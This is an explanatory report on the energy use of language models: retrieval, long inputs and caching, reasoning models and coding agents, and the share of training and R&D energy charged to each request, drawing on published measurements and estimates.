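RAGMark's measurements support the common claim that most of the energy retrieval adds comes from the last step, when the model reads a longer input. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, used 30 joules on its GPU to answer a question without retrieval, 87 joules with five passages and 158 joules with ten. Embedding and searching together took under 35 milliseconds. A GPU rated at 400 watts can use at most 14 joules in that time, so at least 114 of the 128 joules that ten passages added went into reading the input and writing the answer.

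The tests handled questions one at a time with general-purpose software, which processes input text much less efficiently than the software that commercial services use. A busy service also uses less energy per lookup because it can run searches in batches. *RVANNS* (2026) measured searches in batches of 1,000 on an index of 10 million vectors, about the size of the Wikipedia one. An A100 used 0.25 joules per search, and a server with a RISC-V processor used 0.14. If efficient software cut the model's 114 joules ninefold, to about 13, the A100 search would still use about 2% as much energy as the model.

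The claim can fail on a small system. Guo, Gao and Bogner (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption*, measured a question-answering system from the Dutch consulting firm Software Improvement Group. Its language model ran on a GPU and everything else ran on ordinary processors, including a database that compared each question with all of its roughly 500,000 passages. The database used just over 4% of the energy. But when the team switched to a smaller embedding model with shorter vectors, the whole system's energy use fell by 38% and the response time halved. The language model probably read about as much text as before, so most of the saving must have come from the lookup. Most likely, the embedding and search were slow, and the whole machine drew power while it waited for them.

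Guo and colleagues also tried using fewer passages. Raising the similarity score a passage needed before the system would use it cut energy by 21%, with no loss of accuracy. Raising it further cut energy by 51%, but accuracy fell by 71% because the filter removed passages the model needed. Clustering or linking the vectors cut energy by about 60% but lost 22 to 32% of the correct answers.

RAGMark got larger savings from reranking without a visible loss of quality. Keeping only the best of ten passages cut the GPU's energy from 158 to 76 joules. Using a second small model instead, to delete less useful words, cut it to 86 joules, and using both cut it to 53. By contrast, *Addressing the sustainable AI trilemma* (2025) found that reranking made retrieval and generation use two to four times as much energy. The size of the reranking model probably explains the difference, since that study found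 that steps that call a language model use far more energy than steps that don't. RAGMark's reranker was a tiny model that added about 24 milliseconds.

None of these measurements covers a search of the public web. In 2009, Google put the energy of one search at 0.3 Wh, the same as a typical chatbot answer uses. If that figure were still right, adding one web search would double the answer's energy use. Epoch AI notes that the true amount could now be lower, because chips have improved, or higher, because searches have become more complex. Google hasn't published a new figure.

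### What a long input costs

Retrieved passages usually add a few thousand tokens, but people also upload whole reports and codebases. Epoch AI estimated that a 500-token GPT-4o answer would use about 2.5 Wh with a 10,000-token input (roughly a long magazine article) and almost 40 Wh with a 100,000-token input (about 200 pages).

The estimate rises so steeply because of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. Epoch AI calculated the operations this takes, assuming no shortcuts. By the same method, a million tokens would use around 4,000 Wh. Google was already offering inputs of one to two million tokens, so Epoch AI concluded that more efficient methods must exist, but it didn't know whether OpenAI used them.

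Two teams have since measured long inputs on open models.

| | Model | What it covers | About 10,000 tokens | About 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (calculated) | GPT-4o, assumed 100 billion active parameters | Whole facility, 500-token answer | 2.5 Wh | Almost 40 Wh |
| Krupp and colleagues | Mistral Small, 6 billion active parameters | GPUs only, 500-token answer | 0.45 Wh | 2.1 Wh |
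| Ruf and Detyniecki, basic software | Llama 3.1 8B | GPU only, reading 112,000 tokens | | 2.1 Wh |
| Ruf and Detyniecki, serving software | Llama 3.1 8B | GPU only, reading 112,000 tokens | | 0.28 Wh |

*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) compared a standard research library with vLLM, software built for serving many users. On the same A100 chip, vLLM read 112,000 tokens in 3.5 seconds using 1,005 joules, while the research library took 25.5 seconds and used 7,600 joules. Both ran the same model and did the same mathematics, and the difference lies mostly in moving data. vLLM compares tokens in blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory, so it seldom has to use the slower main memory. Its energy per token hardly changed for inputs up to about 32,000 tokens.

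Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, tested inputs from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and fitted an equation to the results. With i for thousands of input tokens and o for thousands of output tokens, the energy in watt-hours for their most closely studied setup, two H200 GPUs handling one request at a time, is about:

energy = 0.077 + 0.0035 × i + 0.0001 × i² + 0.57 × o + 0.0086 × i × o

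The i and i² terms give the energy used to read the input. They are equal at about 35,000 tokens, close to the length at which Ruf and Detyniecki saw energy per token begin to rise. Below that length, reading energy grows roughly in proportion to the input, and well above it the i² term dominates. Efficient software therefore delays the steep growth but doesn't prevent it. At 200,000 tokens the i² term alone is 4 Wh.

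The last term, the interaction between reading and writing, reflects the key-value cache that the model reads for every output token. With 100,000 input tokens, each output token uses about two and a half times as much energy as with almost none. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found a clear rise in energy per output token with shorter inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but in only four of the ten models tested.

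The measurements can't show whether 40 Wh was right for GPT-4o, because the models were much smaller and the GPU readings leave out the energy used by the host and the building. The measurements also differ. Krupp and colleagues' equation gives 1.3 Wh for reading 100,000 tokens, nearly five times Ruf and Detyniecki's vLLM figure for a slightly longer input. The Mistral model has few active parameters but 119 billion in total, so it needs at least two GPUs. Krupp and colleagues also began every prompt with a random string so that the server couldn't reuse earlier work. Ruf and Detyniecki built their prompts by repeating the same text and don't describe any such precaution, so their figure could be too low.

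Reading a long input can use more energy than generating a short answer, according to Ruf and Detyniecki's figures. This conflicts with their conclusion that input tokens use effectively negligible energy compared with output tokens, even beyond 100,000 input tokens. With 112,000 input tokens, each output token used 6.8 joules, about 750 times as much as an input token. The 128-token answers in their test therefore used about 860 joules, less than the 1,005 joules used to read the input. In a commercial service, batching would greatly reduce the energy used per output token, so reading the input would account for an even larger share of the total.

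*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* reaches a similar conclusion from tests that used inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and 256-token answers. That range covers most ordinary chat but not uploaded reports.

### Reading once, answering many times

Input caching avoids most of the repeated processing. When a user uploads a report and asks five questions about it, the operator can keep the key-value cache from the first question, so the model processes only the new text for later ones. Epoch AI therefore describes its 2.5 Wh and 40 Wh figures as upfront costs.

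In Krupp and colleagues' equation, caching removes the two reading terms but leaves the interaction term, because the model still uses the whole stored input as it writes. A 500-token answer about a 100,000-token document would use 2.1 Wh for the first question and about 0.8 Wh for each later one. The later figure is still about twice the 0.36 Wh that the equation gives for an answer with no long input.

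Caches take up much more room than text. For Llama 3.1 8B in 16-bit format, the cache needs about 130 kilobytes per token, so a 112,000-token input fills nearly 15 gigabytes, while its text takes less than half a megabyte. Researchers have proposed saving caches on solid-state drives. At the 11 watts per terabyte implied by Meta's ratio, storing this one would draw about 0.16 watts. Reading the input again takes 1,005 joules, enough to power that storage for about an hour and three quarters. Keeping the cache longer than that without another question uses more energy than rereading the input. Larger models and less efficient software increase the energy needed for rereading, which justifies keeping the cache longer.

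Caching works only when a new input begins with exactly the same tokens as an old one, because each token's stored results depend on everything before it. It works well for an operator's standing instructions, since every conversation starts with them, but usually poorly for retrieved passages. When Guo and colleagues turned on caching in their question-answering system, it found reusable text only 1.1% of the time and saved nothing, because the questions and the passages had little in common.

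### When retrieval saves energy

Retrieval uses energy, but it can also save some if it lets an operator use a smaller model or shortens the model's answer.

In RAGMark's tests, a 1-billion-parameter model given five passages used 20 joules on its main GPU, a third less than the 8-billion-parameter model given none. This is a useful saving only if the small model's answers are as good, which is plausible when the passages contain the answer but less so when the problem needs long reasoning. RAGMark found that retrieval improved answer quality but that the gains leveled off at three passages, so an operator who adds ten uses extra energy for little benefit.

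The possible saving is larger among bigger models. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.09 Wh for an answer from Llama 3.1 70B and 0.39 Wh for one from the 405B version. In the Carnegie Mellon tests with 16 simultaneous requests, an output token used about 34 times as much energy as an input token, so reading ten Wikipedia passages, nearly 3,000 tokens, takes about as much energy as writing 85 tokens. If that ratio held for the 70B model, retrieval would add roughly 0.03 Wh, and the total would still be less than a third of the 405B model's.

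By the same ratio, retrieval offsets its own energy use on a single model if it shortens the answer by about 85 tokens, or 65 words. A chatbot that finds the right paragraph may well write less than one that has to cover several possibilities. But many services add retrieval to make the same large model more accurate, and if the answers stay the same length, processing the retrieved passages only adds to the energy used.

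Cutting the input can also lengthen the output. Johnson sent benchmark questions, mostly on code, math and reasoning, to commercial models after an automatic tool had deleted some of the words. With 70% of the text removed, DeepSeek-Chat wrote 798 tokens on average instead of 21, and Johnson estimated from token counts that it used more than 20 times as much energy. The energy wasn't metered, but the extra output is enough to outweigh any saving from a shorter prompt. GPT-4o mini showed no such jump. Johnson's questions had few unnecessary words, whereas RAGMark's tool trimmed Wikipedia passages that were mostly irrelevant.

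## Reasoning models and agents: one question, many requests

Retrieval makes a single request longer, while reasoning models and agents raise energy use in other ways. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before its answer. An agent may send dozens of requests in response to one message because it works in a loop, calling a tool such as a file search or a test run, reading the result and choosing the next step.

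Energy "per request" and "per prompt" then mean very different things. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analyzed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their central estimate was 248 kilowatt-hours. That total is very uncertain, but whatever its true value, the choice of unit changes the result fivefold or more:

| Unit | Number | Energy per unit |
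|---|---|---|
| Request | 3,829 | 65 Wh |
| User prompt | 994 | 250 Wh |
| Task | 746 | 330 Wh |
| Session | 42 | 5,900 Wh |

A task here is any job the engineer asked for, whether or not the agent did it properly. If half the tasks had failed, the energy per successful task would be about 660 Wh.

### Long answers from a single request

Oviedo and colleagues also simulated long answers with the method behind their 0.31 Wh estimate. They raised the median output from 300 tokens to 5,000, with half of the answers between 2,040 and 9,717 tokens. The median energy rose to 3.91 Wh, with the middle half of the results between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the median was 10.6 Wh.

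These figures are probably too low for the longest answers. The speed benchmarks covered outputs of up to 4,000 tokens, and the simulation assumes the same speed for longer outputs, but real servers slow down as the key-value cache grows.

Oviedo and colleagues suggest treating an agent's work as several queries and adding up the output tokens. But they exclude tool calls, the management of long contexts and orchestration (coordinating the steps). These omissions hardly matter for a math puzzle, but they matter more for a coding agent, which reads far more than it writes.

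Measurements suggest that a reasoning model uses more energy mainly because it writes more. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a whole server with two Nvidia GPUs while Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, solved competition math problems. With extended reasoning on, the model wrote 10,506 tokens per problem instead of 5,991 and used 87 Wh instead of 50. The energy per token differed by less than 1%.

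The 87 Wh is far above 3.91 Wh because the server solved one problem at a time. It used 29.8 joules per token, compared with 0.92 when it answered 16 chat requests per second. At 0.92 joules per token, the same 10,506 tokens would use about 2.7 Wh.

### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it, is already long before the developer types anything. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, found that his Claude Code sessions began with about 22,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions. Assume that each request writes 300 tokens and that each step adds 3,000 tokens to the context, mostly tool results:

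1. **Plan.** The model reads the 22,000 tokens and the developer's message, and decides to search the project.
2. **Read files.** The developer's computer runs the search and sends back the results along with the whole conversation so far. After three more file reads, the fifth request has a context of 34,000 tokens.
3. **Edit and test.** The model changes the code and runs the tests. By the tenth request the context is 49,000 tokens.
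4. **Retry.** The tests fail. The model needs five more requests to read the error, correct the code and run the tests again, and the context reaches 64,000 tokens.

The first ten requests process 355,000 input tokens in total. The retry's five requests process another 290,000, which is 82% as much text in half as many requests. Input caching avoids most of this processing, but not all of it.

The model writes only 4,500 tokens over the whole task. Counting output alone, as Oviedo and colleagues suggest, gives roughly 3.5 Wh. Applying Couch's energy factors for each kind of token gives about 53 Wh if the standing instructions are already cached, of which 44 Wh is for input.

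### Two audits of Claude Code

Claude Code stores the token counts of every request on the user's computer, so users can see exactly how much text the model processed. But estimating energy use from those counts takes guesswork, because Anthropic publishes no energy figures.

Couch, a software developer, started from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, which put a GPT-4o request with 100,000 input tokens at almost 40 Wh. He then assumed that energy follows Anthropic's prices:

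- Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Splitting the 40 Wh in that ratio gives 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens.
- Cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, so he assigned it 39 Wh per million tokens.
- Writing new input to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input, or about 490 Wh per million tokens.

His median session had 24 requests, five from messages he typed and 19 from tool results. It processed 592,439 tokens and used an estimated 41 Wh. On a median day, he ran two or three sessions at once for several hours and used about 1,300 Wh, as much as 4,400 typical chat queries at 0.3 Wh each.

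Couch calls this "napkin math," and he chose the 100,000-token case to be pessimistic. When he repeated the calculation with Epoch AI's shorter examples, he got about 200 and 110 Wh per million input tokens. Those rates would lower his median day to about 670 or 370 Wh, which is still more than a thousand chat queries would use.

Other starting points give higher results. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) also splits a published figure between input and output tokens, but it starts from 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. Using Couch's factors, the estimate for that prompt would be 6.8 Wh.

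In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, describes a larger audit he did in the summer of 2026. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code. These triggered more than 14,000 requests, about 12 per prompt, that processed 3.2 billion tokens in total. He applied three sets of published energy factors, including Couch's, and estimated a total of about 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330.

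Dividing 170 kilowatt-hours by 1,138 prompts gives about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the 0.24 Wh that Google reported for Gemini. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reported that his median prompt used about 150 kilowatt-hours. The unit should be watt-hours, since 600 × 0.24 Wh is 144 Wh. At 150 kilowatt-hours each, the 1,138 prompts would have used about as much electricity as an average American household uses in 16 years.

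The factor of 600 is also less reliable because it divides Hausfather's mean of 150 Wh by Google's median. A few very large jobs probably raised his mean, since he used 11 kilowatt-hours on his heaviest day and 3 on an average day. Comparing two medians or two means would probably give a smaller ratio, but nobody has published the numbers needed to calculate it.

Other figures for agents add little independent support. A third personal audit, *AI and Energy* (2026), estimated 100 kilowatt-hours for nearly two billion tokens in a month, or about 50 Wh per million tokens. That is close to Hausfather's 53 and not far from Couch's 69, but the estimates draw on the same few sources, so their agreement is expected. Bahi's *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates, lists 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent and 2,150 Wh for a developer's day. The first is Hausfather's figure, and the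 second is the midpoint between his average day and Couch's median day. Bahi calls the agent figures the least certain in the database.

### What a reread token costs

Cached tokens made up 96% of the tokens Hausfather used, so his total depends heavily on how much energy a cached token takes. He assumed it takes 10% of the energy of a fresh one, the same ratio as their prices, and tried 1% and 25% as low and high limits. The three totals fit a straight line, with about 63 kilowatt-hours for everything except cached tokens and about 10.7 more for each percentage point in the assumed ratio. The last column of the table is calculated from that line.

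| Energy of a cached token compared with a fresh one | Total for eight weeks | Mean per prompt | Share from cached tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 kWh | 60 Wh | 15% |
| 10% | 170 kWh | 150 Wh | 63% |
| 25% | 330 kWh | 290 Wh | 81% |

Even at 1%, the mean prompt used 250 times Google's figure. So the exact multiple depends on how much energy caching is assumed to use, but the broad conclusion that agents use far more energy than chat does not.

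A fixed energy per cached token is also a crude approximation of the hardware's energy use. The model reads the stored context once for every token it writes, so the energy used for these reads depends on the length of the context multiplied by the length of the output. A request that writes 1,000 tokens reads its cache about a hundred times as often as one that writes ten.

Vartziotis and colleagues included this multiplication in their estimate. Their engineer used 0.99 billion tokens, 95% of them cached. The table shows how the total for the same logs changes depending on how cached tokens are treated.

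| Treatment of cached tokens | Total for ten weeks |
|---|---|
| Ignored, along with all other input (EcoLogits, an open-source estimator) | 9.9 kWh |
| Free | 37 kWh |
| Couch's 39 Wh per million | 67 kWh |
| Reread for every output token | 248 kWh |
| Processed again as fresh input | 456 kWh |

The estimate of 248 kilowatt-hours ranges from 105 to 585 because nobody outside Anthropic knows the size of its models. Reading the cache accounts for about 90% of the servers' estimated energy, but Vartziotis and colleagues took that part of the formula from tests on short requests without caching. If reading memory took only as much energy per bit as an H100 uses when it streams data at full power, the low estimate would fall from 105 to 33 kilowatt-hours. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are toward the high end of what is plausible.

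Metered data on long inputs suggest the same. A typical request in the engineer's logs had about 153,000 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. The equation that Krupp and colleagues fitted to GPU measurements gives about 0.5 Wh for reading that much cache, while the low estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues is 3.7 Wh. Some of the difference may be due to model size, since Krupp and colleagues tested a model with only 6 billion active parameters.

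The engineer's habits also affected energy use. The average cached context grew from 70,000 tokens per request early in a session to 372,000 near the end, mostly because each new task carried along the text of earlier ones. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for every task would have cut the energy by about 60%. The real saving would be smaller, since the agent would have to find some of the lost information again.

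Token logs can also give wrong totals. Claude Code repeats the full token count on several lines for each response, so Hausfather would have more than doubled his total if he had added up every line. The main log also undercounts the work of subagents, which are separate copies of the agent that take on jobs with their own context. It records only a subagent's last request, which understated the subagents' tokens tenfold in the engineer's case. Correcting this raised the energy estimate by only about 5%, because subagents did a small part of the work and mostly ran on a smaller model.

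### The energy of running tools

Neither personal audit includes the computers that run the agent's tools. Hausfather considers his laptop's 50 watts negligible beside his central estimate of 3 kilowatt-hours a day. Over eight hours the laptop would use 0.4 kilowatt-hours, 13% of that estimate and a third of his lowest, but it would have been on for much of that time anyway.

Luo and colleagues metered both the model and its tools on one server. Their agent worked through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the repair. Each task used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, over what works out to about 35 minutes. The GPUs drew 56% of the power, the ordinary processors 24%, memory 1%, and fans, power conversion and other parts the rest. Nearly half of the tool calls were shell commands, which often ran tests, and a quarter were file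 reads.

Most of the processors' 24% did not come from running tools. The processors drew 333 watts during the coding tasks and about 340 watts when the same server answered chat messages without tools. GPU power fell from about 800 to 150 watts while a tool ran but averaged 785 watts, so the pauses can't have taken up much of the time. Tools probably used little extra electricity in this test, but the result would be different for a project whose tests take an hour to run.

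The lack of batching explains most of the 830 Wh. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server used for chat at its busiest. The math problems, which the server also handled one at a time but without tools, used 32 times as much. The agent's longer context and tools therefore account for only about another factor of two.

If a service could batch coding tasks as tightly as chat messages, each task would use about 26 Wh. A real service can't, because the long contexts fill memory. The leading models are also probably much larger than 27 billion parameters. A commercial agent could use either more or less than 830 Wh per task.

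Batching would also reduce the energy wasted while a model waits for a tool, because in a busy service the GPU can work on other people's requests during those pauses. Parolari (2026), in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*, reports on a study from the South Korean university KAIST in which some agent queries used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot, partly because GPUs stayed on while tools ran.

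Studies differ in how they account for the energy used by an agent's tools. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026), which tested coding agents on commercial models, counts only the model's energy and excludes the energy used to set up the software and run the tools and tests. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured GPUs, processors and memory, and found that agents with more complex designs generally used more energy.

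The CLEER dashboard from Sustainable AI Group also shows light, typical and heavy agent sessions, based on records of coding agents. Its stated scope doesn't mention the machines that run the agents' tools. Because the dashboard assigns every model the same token counts, a model that needs three attempts at a task can look as efficient as one that succeeds the first time.

### Energy per finished task

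Failed attempts use energy too. *AgentStop* (2026) tested a small open model that runs on a personal computer, with 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active. The model solved 18.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and an attempt could take 50 to 60 requests. Each failed attempt used about 3.0 Wh, compared with 0.35 Wh for a failed attempt at a web research question. At that success rate, the model fails 4.3 times for every task it solves, so failures add about 13 Wh to the energy used per solved task.

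*Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) adds up the energy of every attempt, including tool calls and the time the machine waits between requests, and divides it by the number of tasks that a separate check confirms as complete. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes the same kind of accounting.

A common reply to figures like Hausfather's 600 is that energy per prompt is a poor comparison, because an agent may do work that would have taken a person hours at a computer, while a chat answer may save a few minutes. Hausfather largely agrees. He says counting prompts is like counting car trips when what matters is how far each one goes.

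This is a good argument against ranking the two by energy per prompt, but it doesn't show that agents save electricity. A 50-watt laptop takes three hours to use 150 Wh, so Hausfather's average prompt would have to save three hours of laptop time to break even. The break-even time would be shorter for a desktop computer with large screens. Finishing early saves electricity only if the computer is then off, and people usually go on to other work instead.

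There is very little evidence on how much work agents replace per watt-hour. Couch, Hausfather, and Vartziotis and colleagues didn't record how long each task would have taken by hand, or whether the person kept the result. In the engineer's logs, the agent used no tools in 46% of tasks. When asked to explain something, it processed a median of 182,000 tokens per task, because the model reread the whole conversation to reply. A chatbot could have answered some of those questions from a short prompt, so comparing the agent's energy use with a chatbot's is fair for them.

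## Training, research and chip manufacture

The estimates so far cover only electricity used after the model was built. Building it takes months of computing on thousands of chips, and the experiments that come first take even more. Google's 0.24 Wh figure leaves out this energy, as do most other per-request figures. Including a share of it can raise the energy of a chat answer by half or multiply it several times, depending on what counts as development and which requests it is divided among.

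### The case for leaving training out

The usual argument has three premises:

- A request is responsible only for energy that it causes, meaning energy nobody would have used without it.
- The developer finished training the model before the request arrived.
- A model doesn't wear out, so using it doesn't bring forward the day when someone has to train it again.

If all of these are true, an extra request adds no training energy. Epoch AI's GPT-4o estimate follows this reasoning, treating training energy as used up front and not part of the marginal energy of using ChatGPT. A car is different because every trip wears it down a little, so a per-kilometer figure can reasonably include some of the energy used to build it.

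The argument is strong for a person deciding whether to send one more prompt to an existing model, because skipping the prompt won't recover any of the electricity that OpenAI used in 2024.

Over a longer period the argument is weaker, because today's use can affect the next model. Companies train new models because they expect people to use them, and they judge that partly by how much people use the current ones. Regular use by millions of people changes a company's plans, though a single message almost never does.

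It is hard to know how much extra requests affect future training. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024, while Epoch AI's estimates of its compute spending that year add up to nearly $7 billion. Investors betting on future demand must have paid for much of the research. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argues that OpenAI was under heavy pressure from rivals, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. A company in that position might train its next model on schedule even if its user numbers stalled. An extra request's effect on future training is therefore probably above zero but below the average share.

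A model's parameters don't wear out with use, but companies still replace the models behind their services. GPT-4o had been available for nine months when Epoch AI made its estimate, and six months later OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model. If a company releases a new model every few months, training is a regular part of the service's energy use.

A service's total electricity use has to include development and idle servers, because the company pays for both to offer the service.

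A defender of the usual figures can reply that any method of assigning a share of training and research energy to each request is a convention. Nobody knows how many requests a model will answer until its owner retires it. Research for one model also helps with later ones. The same model may answer chats, write code and generate training data for a smaller model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Anthropic's servers would have handled those as ordinary requests, but for MiniMax they were part of development. Measurement can't settle which company's total should include the energy they used.

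Dividing training energy among requests requires a rule, so a request's training share should not be presented as a measurement. But leaving training out is also a convention, and it makes the shares add up to less than the total energy used. Dividing a batch's energy among its requests requires a rule too, and that is not treated as a reason to count each request's energy as zero.

### One training run over nine months of messages

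OpenAI hasn't published the energy used to train GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimated it from models of similar scale, including Llama 3.1 and the original GPT-4, whose training runs drew about 20 to 25 megawatts for around three months. ChatGPT's users were sending about a billion messages a day. Over the nine months that GPT-4o had been available, the calculation is:

- 20 to 25 megawatts × 90 days × 24 hours = 43 to 54 gigawatt-hours
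- 1 billion messages a day × 270 days = 270 billion messages
- 43 to 54 gigawatt-hours ÷ 270 billion = 0.16 to 0.20 Wh per message

At 0.3 Wh each, answering the same messages would have used 81 gigawatt-hours, so training the model took as much energy as five or six months of answers. Epoch AI instead divided the training energy by the number of users and concluded that it was not very significant per user. With 300 million users, it comes to 140 to 180 Wh per person, which a 10-watt light bulb uses in 14 to 18 hours.

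The two counts in the division are rough. The smaller GPT-4o mini answered some of the messages, which would raise GPT-4o's training energy per message. GPT-4o also answered requests from software developers and from Microsoft's products, which would lower the figure. Traffic and time in service affect the figure more. The table divides the energy of a 50-gigawatt-hour training run among different numbers of requests.

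| Requests per day | In use for 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.56 Wh | 0.19 Wh | 0.09 Wh |
| 100 million | 5.6 Wh | 1.9 Wh | 0.93 Wh |
| 10 million | 56 Wh | 19 Wh | 9.3 Wh |

Training adds modestly to the energy that one of the world's most popular chatbots uses to answer requests, but a model of the same size with a hundredth of the traffic uses many times more energy in training than in answering.

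Training newer models may have used more energy. Ostrovsky estimates that recent frontier training runs used around 10^26 operations. On H100 chips at 25% compute utilization, a run of that size takes about 112 million chip-hours and uses roughly 120 to 170 gigawatt-hours, two to four times the GPT-4o estimate. Newer chips would use less energy.

Even that may be too high for many models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the website LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes his remark that many used "considerably less" and notes that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. A commenter there points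 out that the largest Claude models could have exceeded the figure, since Kaplan said only "most".

Energy estimates based on operation counts can be too low for reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out its attempts token by token, and chips reach a much smaller share of their theoretical speed at that than at ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and well under that in reinforcement learning. Two models trained with the same number of operations can therefore use quite different amounts of electricity.

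### Final runs and the research behind them

The final training run produces the version a company releases. Denain and Wu write that developers first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all this R&D compute in 2024. The final runs of the models it released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 accounted for about 10% of that.

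If energy follows the same split, all R&D used ten times as much energy as the final training runs. Those runs account for 0.16 to 0.20 Wh per message, so the R&D total would be roughly 1.6 to 2 Wh per message, five to seven times the energy of the answer.

Denain and Wu tested whether OpenAI was unusual. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how many operations the final runs took and convert them to dollars:

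cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research for Hailuo. All three companies spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final runs, but the ratio of total R&D compute to final-run compute could be anywhere from about 4 to 10.

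These are shares of spending, and the shares of energy are probably a little different. Denain and Wu point out that chips do less useful work during research because they wait between experiments and jobs fail and need debugging. A waiting chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power. If chips used for the rest of R&D drew 70% as much power on average as chips in a final run, a final run with 10% of the spending would use about 14% of the energy. The multiplier would fall from 10 to about 7, and the R&D share would fall to between 1.2 and 1.5 Wh per message.

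The computing used for the final training run can also fall while the total used for development rises. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found better methods for the later stages of training. In Epoch AI's illustration, those methods let a developer spend $22 million to match a model that cost $202 million to train. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. A company that published only the energy of its final run could report a large drop in a year when its total electricity use for development rose.

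Epoch AI adds that it's unclear what counts as training. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one, and it's debatable whether the small model's total should include the energy used to train the large one.

### Scaling by what companies spend

Another method avoids estimating any training run. It takes the energy of an answer and multiplies it by the ratio of R&D to inference spending, where inference means running finished models. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's inference compute in 2024 at $1.8 billion, not counting what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products:

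0.3 Wh × $5 billion ÷ $1.8 billion = 0.83 Wh

Rounding the inference spending to $2 billion gives 0.75 Wh. The $5 billion is partly an assumption, because it includes research compute for which OpenAI reported $1 billion spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, making $2 billion in all. If it meant four years, the total would be $7 billion and each answer's share 1.17 Wh.

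Epoch AI has also collected figures for three other developers. The last column applies each ratio to a 0.3 Wh answer, although the companies' real answers will use different amounts of energy.

| Company | R&D compute | Inference compute | Ratio | R&D share of a 0.3 Wh answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 | 0.46 Wh |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 | 0.83 Wh |
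| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 | 1.1 Wh |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 | 6.1 Wh |

Z.ai's ratio is so high because it had few paying users in that period, not because its research was unusually wasteful. The Anthropic figures are less certain than those of the two Chinese companies because Epoch AI worked them out from press reports.

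Anthropic's filing for its 2026 stock market listing shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic therefore spent at least 1.5 times as much on R&D as on serving, even though Claude had far more use than a year earlier. Research spending did not fall relative to serving as revenue grew, which supports the view that training is a continuing expense.

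The same filing suggests that one final training run has become a small share of R&D compute spending. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $225 million. That is about 5% of Anthropic's R&D compute spending for the half-year, if R&D took just over half of the $8.9 billion. The estimate is rough because Anthropic trained on several kinds of chip at prices it hasn't published. It also covers only one run, and the company released more than one model.

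### Why the two methods disagree

For OpenAI in 2024, estimates based on the training run come to 1.6 to 2 Wh per message, and an estimate based on spending comes to about 0.8 Wh. The methods differ in how much R&D they count and in how many uses they divide it among.

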